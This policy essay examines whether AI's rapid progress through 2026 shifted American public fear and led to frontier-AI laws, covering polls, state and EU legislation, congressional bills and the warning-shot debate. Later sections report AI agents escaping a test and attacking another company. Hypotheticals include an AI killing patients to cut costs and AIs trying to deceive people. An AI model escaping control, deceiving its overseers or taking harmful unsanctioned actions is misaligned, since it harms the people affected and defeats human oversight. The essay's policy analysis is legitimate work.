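Fear for jobs is older and steadier. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). A smaller share, 53%, feared in June 2026 that AI could put someone in their own household out of work, with little difference by age, sex or education, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that most Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, as they had over the past year. The full CBS News results (2026) show that 78% thought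 AI companies were trying to replace human workers.

Fears about jobs and human survival are hard to separate. CBS found in September that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*. He did not think he could do anything about it. Many Americans said the same in 1946 when Eberhart's interviewers asked why they were not worried about the atomic bomb.

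### Which fears make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which of these fears a campaign could best use to get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

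The researchers used a method called maximum difference scaling to rank the 18 messages. In each of 15 questions, each person saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, which gave the researchers enough choices to rank them all.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons scored in the middle, and those about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

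Trippenbach and colleagues suggest some reasons why warnings of extinction fail to move people. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They also underestimate growth that keeps doubling, so an accelerating technology does not feel as fast as it is. And they engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives. The researchers argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected the public because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of other cities. If the researchers are right, Douthat's burst of progress would need to give people something like those pictures, and a rising score on a test would not be enough. But the experiment measured which messages people preferred, not why.

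The ranking shows only how the messages compared with each other, because people always had to choose between them. All 18 might have moved people, or none of them. Last place for existential risk therefore does not mean that those messages had no effect, much as Cygnal's 1% does not mean that voters did not care about AI. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could greatly change its average. A message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real did so poorly that it lowered the average for mental health. The researchers did not record whether anyone went on to sign a petition, and they ran the survey nine months before the break-ins.

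Even the most persuasive theme may not lead to political pressure. In focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A fear about children seems easier to turn into a demand for rules. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the experts' warnings of 2023. They rose only in late August 2025, after news that the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot, had led to a lawsuit. As with the crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, people responded to a victim whose name they knew. The news was about what a widely used chatbot might have done, not a new advance.

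### Was acceleration the cause?

The share of people who feared an AI catastrophe barely changed as AI sped up, so the evidence that acceleration increased this fear is weak. General worry about AI did rise, but several other things changed over the same years, so acceleration may not have caused it.

Between the two Fox polls, Donald Trump returned to the presidency and promoted rapid AI development, so some of his opponents may have turned against AI because he supported it. Worry rose by 10 points among Democrats, which fits that explanation. But it also rose by 11 points among independents, so party loyalty is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

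Money worries were another factor. In October 2026 an Ipsos index of consumer confidence fell to its lowest since October 2011. People already struggling to pay their bills have more reason to resent an industry that might raise those bills or take their jobs. The same month, 83% of Americans told Ipsos that the world was changing too fast, the highest share since it first asked in 2024. AI may have contributed to that feeling, but so may rising prices and a war with Iran.

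The companies' own warnings are harder to classify. Persily thought executives had added to public anxiety by talking openly about job losses and other dangers. Those executives were reacting partly to the progress of their own models, so faster progress may have raised public fear indirectly, through their warnings. If so, people were responding to experts' alarm, as newspapers did after Asilomar, rather than to anything they had seen the technology do.

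There is a better case that acceleration made AI matter more in politics between mid-2025 and the midterms. No pollster seems to have asked the same question at both dates, so the size of the increase is unknown. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win, though Cygnal's figure suggests that very few people voted on AI alone.

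Faster progress probably contributed to that anger indirectly. Companies were building data centres quickly to train and run more powerful models, and the buildings provoked local opposition, as large nuclear reactors had. But residents were objecting to the construction and its costs, and would probably have objected to a slower technology that used as much land, water and electricity. These polls give little reason to think that many voters would have acted on the same leap in ability if it had needed no new buildings.

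## Has AI's acceleration produced binding rules?

Governments can regulate a technology without waiting for public opinion to change, as the NIH did with gene splicing. The European Union and several American states passed the first laws on frontier AI while Americans' fear of an AI catastrophe stayed roughly level. How much AI's acceleration contributed to these laws depends on when each one began and how much of it survived.

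### Europe began before ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As it had with modified crops, the Commission wanted to stop national rules from splitting the common market. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk. It banned a few, such as governments scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set conditions for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It had no specific rules for models with thousands of possible uses.

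ChatGPT made that gap obvious, though some governments had already noticed it. France drafted rules for general-purpose systems in May 2022, while chairing the talks between member states. The 27 governments agreed on a version within a week of ChatGPT's release, too soon to have written it in response. The European Parliament went further in June 2023, proposing duties for the companies that build the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect European start-ups such as Mistral. Negotiators reached a compromise in December.

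Under the compromise, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer of such a model must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Most of these duties are disclosure, but the Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, which is a form of audit.

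The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and took effect in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine those developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

The rules for high-risk uses were due on the same day, but the EU postponed them. Companies and several governments had complained that the act would hold Europe back, and the technical standards were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some of these rules and 2 August 2028 for others. The amendment that postponed them also banned AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The ban followed a scandal the previous winter over Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI,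 which had edited pictures of real people to undress them when users asked.

Europe is a difficult case for Douthat's argument, because the most far-reaching AI law of the period began without a burst of progress. ChatGPT probably strengthened its rules for the most capable models, which the three governments might otherwise have left to the companies. But the faster progress of 2025 and 2026 coincided with a delay. The amendment took effect in July 2026, the month the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face, although legislators had negotiated it earlier.

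### California's veto and the law that followed

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent mass deaths and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and be able to shut a model down.

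California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, regardless of how people used them, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

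Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and in a June 2025 report they favoured making companies publish their safety practices and report incidents. Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines, without the earlier bill's outside audits and shutdown requirement, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains that SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes frontier laboratories publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

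AI became far more capable in the year between Newsom's veto of the first bill and his signing of the second, yet the law California ended up with was weaker than the bill he had vetoed. Progress may have kept the legislature working on the issue, but the second bill got signed because it required less, as Wilson's account of costly and cheap rules would predict.

### Washington against the states

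The United States had a binding disclosure rule for a while. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required companies to report the training of very large models and share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, soon after returning to office.

Republicans in Congress then tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The Senate removed the freeze on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Senate support for safety rules was weaker than that margin suggests. Many senators wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or on the copying of musicians' voices, and even Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the freeze, voted to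 remove it once he had lost.

That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, objects that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. Butler may well be right, but federal pressure can lead states to weaken or drop their laws even without a court ruling.

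In February 2026 a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that a state AI bill was "unfixable". The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was also a Republican, and his bill asked for little more than California already required. It cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so the White House's opposition to his bill did not stop Republican voters from nominating him.

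Colorado weakened a law it had already passed. Its 2024 act mainly addressed discrimination by AI systems that make decisions about people, such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

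### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after lawmakers promised to bring it closer to California's law. The amendments removed the prohibition. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

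New York's final act is still stricter than California's in some respects. From 1 January 2027, companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This requirement matters because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a company's internal test.

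Illinois went further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits to similar duties. The audits check compliance, so their value depends partly on how demanding a company's safety plan is. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026, days before the break-in at Hugging Face. If he had signed it a month later, most people would probably have assumed that the break-in prompted it.

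These three state laws all came after ChatGPT, and it is hard to imagine a legislature setting a threshold of 10^26 calculations before anyone was close to training such a model. But all three came before the alarming summer of 2026. Specialists and legislators wrote them, drawing on expert reports and one another's bills, with no mass movement behind them. The gene-splicing guidelines also came from elite-led rule-making, but in this case state legislatures had to pass statutes.

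New York acted again in October 2026, when Hochul signed a law restricting how chatbots behave towards minors, including their use of flattery and emotional manipulation. The law addresses harm from products already in wide use, and it would have made sense even if AI had stopped improving the year before.

### What Congress proposed after the break-ins

Work on the main federal bill also began before the summer's incidents. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, just after the break-in became public.

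The FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to report incidents and submit to independent audits. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would also let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend the development or use of a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be narrower than a moratorium because it would apply to a single project, but it would go further than any state law allows.

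By mid-September, AI companies themselves were asking for a slowdown, and members of Congress were proposing more bills. One from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require companies to keep a "kill switch" for powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no bill had enough support to move, and Trump was calling the issue a "hoax". Senator John Kennedy, a Republican who has his own kill-switch bill, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the weeks after them.

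On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest measure. Their bill would ban superintelligence, which it describes as AI that exceeds human thinking across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then submit plans before developing a model and need final approval before releasing it. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban by treaty. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach".

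Six days later, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. It commits the companies to internal and external safety audits. That commitment matches the audit rung, but the accord is voluntary, so it is not a safety-driven regime. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". A company that breaks its promise may be embarrassed, but the accord gives the government no new way to punish it. The accord may also have made a statute look less urgent, although AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

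### Money on both sides

Supporters of AI regulation may have spent more than opponents in the 2026 campaign, although on Wilson's theory most of the money should have come from opponents. Leading the Future, a fundraising network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and others in the industry, wants light federal rules that override state laws. It spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Public First, which wants stricter oversight, says it spent more than $63 million.

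Supporters of regulation also had industry money. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million, a quarter of the $80 million the group said it had raised by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's leaders have warned about AI risk for years and probably mean it. A company that already publishes safety plans would also lose less than its rivals from a law requiring them. Wilson did not expect the regulated industry to split in this way.

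Totals for the campaign vary with the counting method. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million in AI spending across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the two groups' combined $117 million. Musk alone spent $445 million on the election, far more than either total.

Win rates are a poor guide to influence because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Of its 48 candidates, 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races undecided. Public First won 10 of 17 (59%). In two races that Leading the Future tried hard to influence, it got the result it wanted in one and not the other. In June it spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15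 million supporting him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November Leading the Future spent between $4 million and $5 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

The Bores race may have hurt the industry more than it helped. NDTV Profit reports that it mobilised AI safety advocates, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Some of the winners were also unreliable allies. Byron Donalds, a Republican backed by over $2 million of the network's advertising, was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

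Industry money therefore doesn't fully explain the absence of a federal law. Companies lost the July 2025 Senate vote 99 to 1, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that a trade group had asked him to veto. But in Congress, donors can block a bill more easily than they can pass one, because a bill has to get through both chambers and past the president, and opponents can stop it at any of those stages.

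### The race with China

Opponents of strict rules most often argue that slowing American companies would let China take the lead. In September 2026 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He also said he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, which is close to Thiel's warning about a world state. As after Sputnik, fear of a rival was pushing the government to move faster.

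The argument has some force against a national moratorium, because Chinese companies would not have to stop and the United States would lose part of whatever advantage advanced AI gives a country. Casar acknowledged that some critics objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Supporters of a pause answer that both countries would be in danger if either lost control of a very capable system, so the president should negotiate. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to agree on inspections and safety standards.

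The argument that regulation would hurt America in its AI race with China is much weaker against less demanding rules. Having to report an accident within 72 hours would barely slow a company down. Trump claimed that America was ahead of China "by a lot", and a larger lead would give the country more time to spend on safety.

American policy on chips did not consistently follow the argument either. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale, though none had shipped. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became a scandal in the autumn, when Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. By its account, within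 weeks the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and the Commerce Department closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad.

House leaders from both parties could agree quickly to limit AI when the limits applied to a rival country. Chip controls may slow the spread of dangerous systems, but they do not require American laboratories to make their models safer.

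### Disputes over state law and committees

Supporters of federal regulation also disagreed among themselves, mainly over whether federal law should override state laws, known as preemption. Companies want a single set of national rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that conflicting state laws are hardest on small businesses. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use.

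Preemption was a main reason for Republicans to support any federal bill, and a reason for many Democrats and safety groups to oppose one. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about risk, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what California, New York and Illinois require. Fiefia said at a debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

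After the election, Trahan proposed a compromise called floor preemption, under which stricter state laws would survive and federal law would override weaker ones. This would satisfy many Democrats but deny the industry much of what it hoped to gain. It would also require someone to decide which of two different laws is stricter. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the end of November.

Disputes over which committee should handle AI were a lesser obstacle. They can cause months of delay, but a united majority could settle them without the president. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a select committee to bring the Senate's work on AI together, and Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee as part of his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as the Democrats' leader. Van Hollen's plan also called for mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van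 Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). Ron Wyden, who was about to become chairman of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details. Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Lau and colleagues note that incoming committee leaders in the House lobbied against a similar panel. Schumer won on 1 December and had not taken a position on the joint committee.

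### Was the election about AI?

The November 2026 elections left Democrats with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate" on AI, citing the exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres important to their choice.

Voters had many other reasons to reject Republicans. CBS News (2026) called the result a referendum on Trump. In its exit polls, most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and military action against Iran was wrong. People whose finances had worsened backed Democrats. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. A president's party also usually loses seats at midterms.

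These reasons are enough to explain a Democratic victory without AI. Anger about data centres may have decided some close races, possibly including South Carolina's, but nobody has shown that it decided control of Congress. Still, what politicians believe about why an election was won can matter as much as the real reason. If new members think that voters want AI regulation, they will act as though they had promised it. The election also sent Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to the House.

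### The position in early December 2026

No federal law on frontier safety existed when AP surveyed the proposals on 4 December. Leading ideas included safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, but lawmakers had not agreed on which to combine or whether to override the states. Republicans controlled Congress until 3 January, and Obernolte hoped to pass the AI bill he had co-written that summer before then, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The newspaper presented this as an attempt to lock in weak rules.

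The new majorities make it easier to pass a law, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives even if every Democrat voted in favour. A modest law on disclosure and audits might win over four Republican senators. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Democrats are much less likely to win the 42 Republicans needed to override a veto for anything Trump strongly opposes.

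### How far the law moved

| Measure | Key date | Rung | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Agreed December 2023 | Disclosure and audit | Binding, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021 | Close to a licence | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Audit | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Disclosure | In force |
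| New York RAISE Act | March 2026 | Disclosure | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Audit, with emergency orders | Before Congress |
| Sanders and Casar bill | September 2026 | Moratorium, then licence | Before Congress |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None, because it is voluntary | Signed |

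In the two years after Newsom's veto, American states went from having almost no law on frontier AI to requiring disclosure in California and New York and audits in Illinois. Europe's rules for the most capable models, which came into force as negotiators had planned in 2023, were about as strict. None of these governments required frontier developers to get a licence before releasing a model, and none stopped development. The federal government weakened its requirements by replacing Biden's reporting rule with a voluntary accord.

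The timing suggests that acceleration played a limited role. It helped persuade legislators that frontier models needed their own rules, and it gave them a threshold to write into law. But the strictest versions of the California and New York bills failed while AI was speeding up. The most dramatic events came after all three state laws, and five months is too short to conclude that those events failed to produce legislation. Congress took longer than that to act on the elixir deaths, even though it already had a bill.

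Acceleration had a clearer effect on what politicians were prepared to propose. In 2024 Newsom rejected an audit law as poorly targeted. Two years later, Senator Sanders and Casar, the chair of the House's progressive caucus, were asking for a moratorium and a treaty. The atomic bomb had a similar effect, leading to the Baruch Plan. By December, hardly anyone outside the Democratic Party's progressive wing had endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, whereas audits had supporters in both parties and among some of the companies that would be audited.

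## If action waits for visible progress, will it come in time?

People who want to wait until AI's dangers are clear face a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course cheaply, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the early years of motoring, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. By the time everyone could see the deaths, fumes and traffic, people had arranged their towns and jobs around driving.

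Frontier AI is becoming harder to change. AP reports that Trump regards the industry as an engine for the American stock market, which gives him a reason to protect it even without a race with China. Its dangers may not become clear with time. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. If she is right, waiting would make AI harder to control without revealing much more about it.

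### How far AI could advance while a law takes effect

Suppose something alarming happens when the best AI models succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Congress passes a law 12 months later, and most of its requirements take effect 18 months after that. If the length of task that models can complete at that success rate doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table uses three doubling times. The numbers are illustrative, not a forecast.

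| Months after the event | Stage | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alarming event | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | Law passes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 30 | Most requirements start | About 6 hours | 32 hours | About 180 hours |

METR's figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply a doubling about every five months, which falls between the two faster cases. The 12 months for passing a law is a guess. The 18-month wait comes from the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider that wait the bill's biggest problem.

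Whether 30 months is too long depends on how much further AI has to advance before it becomes dangerous. If the danger began at 100-hour tasks, AI would reach it in about 80 months with the longest doubling time, 40 months with the middle one and 27 months with the shortest. The law would be late only in the last case. Nobody knows where the danger begins, though, and task length is a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Progress could also slow down.

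Some measures can start sooner. The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary halt development almost immediately by emergency order. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December, three months after September's voluntary accord, to hire outside safety auditors. The Irreplaceable campaign wants to halt all frontier development to give Congress time to write a good law. A halt would solve the timing problem, but it would normally require its own, more controversial law.

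### Will there ever be a clear signal?

The calculation assumes that an alarming event prompts Congress to act. Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that nothing would have that effect before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.

Yudkowsky's argument rests partly on the premise that people ignore danger because they are afraid of looking foolish. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students on their own reacted 75% of the time, but groups of three reacted in only three of eight trials. Students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks each person tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried. A fire alarm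 is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

Yudkowsky's other main premise is that experts will dispute every sign of AGI until it arrives. One thing people learned when a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 was that chess required less general intelligence than they had supposed. Even leading experts can misjudge how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.

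In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) expected people to see new security risks coming long before they arrived, and quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks's prediction that annoying machines would come before dangerous ones. This does not fully answer Yudkowsky, because the students in the smoke experiment he cites also saw the smoke, and often failed to act. A better reply is that fire alarms work because people install them and practise obeying them. A government could similarly decide in advance that a particular test result will count as an alarm.

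### Would a disaster change much?

In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares (2022), a colleague of Yudkowsky's, doubted that even a disaster would be enough. He thought COVID-19 should have led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Governments did not agree on a ban, even though it would have cost little because few scientists do this work and public money often pays for it. Soares expected governments to respond even less well to AI, because AI companies have far more money at stake and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

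Critics replied that one failure is weak evidence about governments in general. As counterexamples, they pointed to the response to the attacks of 11 September, the Y2K computer repairs, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons. COVID-19 was also an unclear warning about laboratories, since scientists still dispute whether it came from one. Smaller but clearer warnings had worked better. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs in federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research. It lifted the pause three years later.

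People could also draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster would probably come from a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might claim that the world needed more powerful AI to defend itself. But the page also says that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government were already prepared to push for one. It cites as a precedent the invasion of Iraq, which some American officials had wanted before the 11 September attacks.

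### Does an event teach people who are not prepared?

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), she argues that an event works as a warning only if people have been prepared for it, so that they already know what it would mean, can recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

She imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their news from such different sources that they may not hear the same warning. The California wildfires,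 which changed votes mainly in Democratic areas, suggest this is a real problem.

The best reply to Elmore is that some events need little explanation. ChatGPT surprised many people who had no theory of AI risk, and European legislators soon proposed new duties for developers. Searches for AI regulation rose after the news of Adam Raine's suicide, without a long campaign to prepare the public. But that story was about chatbot safety, and it did not naturally lead people to think about losing control of AI. Preparing the public may matter less for getting a reaction than for connecting that reaction to a particular risk.

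### Will society respond as AI spreads?

The forecaster Matthew Barnett was more optimistic. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), he argued that AI would improve noticeably over several years, giving people time to study its failures. He also thought that governments often listen to experts, and that people naturally don't want to be killed. He noted that Biden had issued an executive order on AI, and Britain had held a summit on AI safety, while the technology still had little effect on the economy. He therefore expected stricter rules as AI spread, and gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible requirements before 2035 for detecting deception by powerful models.

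Even if all of this is right, the rules could still come too late, because a steady response can fall behind a technology that improves exponentially. Barnett did not claim that the policies of 2023 were sufficient. He explained in a later comment that he was predicting the direction of policy, and that he worried more about governments making bad rules than making none. His example was a 1998 US copyright law that banned bypassing copy protection even when the copying itself was legal. Critics say the law discouraged useful research on encryption.

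### Which predictions have held up so far?

Events up to December 2026 fit Barnett's prediction about the direction of regulation fairly well. Three states passed laws on frontier AI, and Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills that would each let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. But Trump revoked Biden's executive order, one of Barnett's main examples, after 15 months, and none of the federal bills has passed. Barnett's forecast about deception extends years into the future.

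Yudkowsky seems to have been too pessimistic about whether people would feel able to express alarm. By September 2026, the heads of several leading companies were calling for a slowdown. In 2022, a commenter on Soares's post reported that a prediction market gave a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That figure now looks low, although some of the executives calling for a slowdown had been worried for years. Yudkowsky did allow that the signs might become blatant shortly before AGI arrived. He was right that people would still dispute them, since Trump was still calling the issue a hoax.

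The break-ins of 2026 partly tested another forecast. A contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* had predicted that catching a model clearly trying to defeat security measures and escape would be an adequate warning. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company, though it is debatable whether they were trying to escape human control permanently. The attack led to hearings and stronger bills, but no federal law by December. Much of that response came from people already working on AI safety, as Elmore would expect.

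No AI system has yet caused a disaster that killed large numbers of people, so Soares's main prediction is untested. Nor has anyone seen how governments would react to a near miss by a system that could have caused a global catastrophe.

### Getting used to gradual change

People may also fail to react because AI's behaviour no longer surprises them. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, people may have been worried but afraid to show it.

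If Anyone Builds It describes a "Lemoine effect", named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot was conscious. Someone raises an alarm when a system is still weak, and others reasonably dismiss it. When a stronger system does something similar, the behavior is no longer news. The writer Gwern Branwen, quoted in a comment on Elmore's post, says early failures look harmless because they are incompetent. People laugh when a small child threatens to kill them, and may react the same way to an AI that tries to deceive them and fails.

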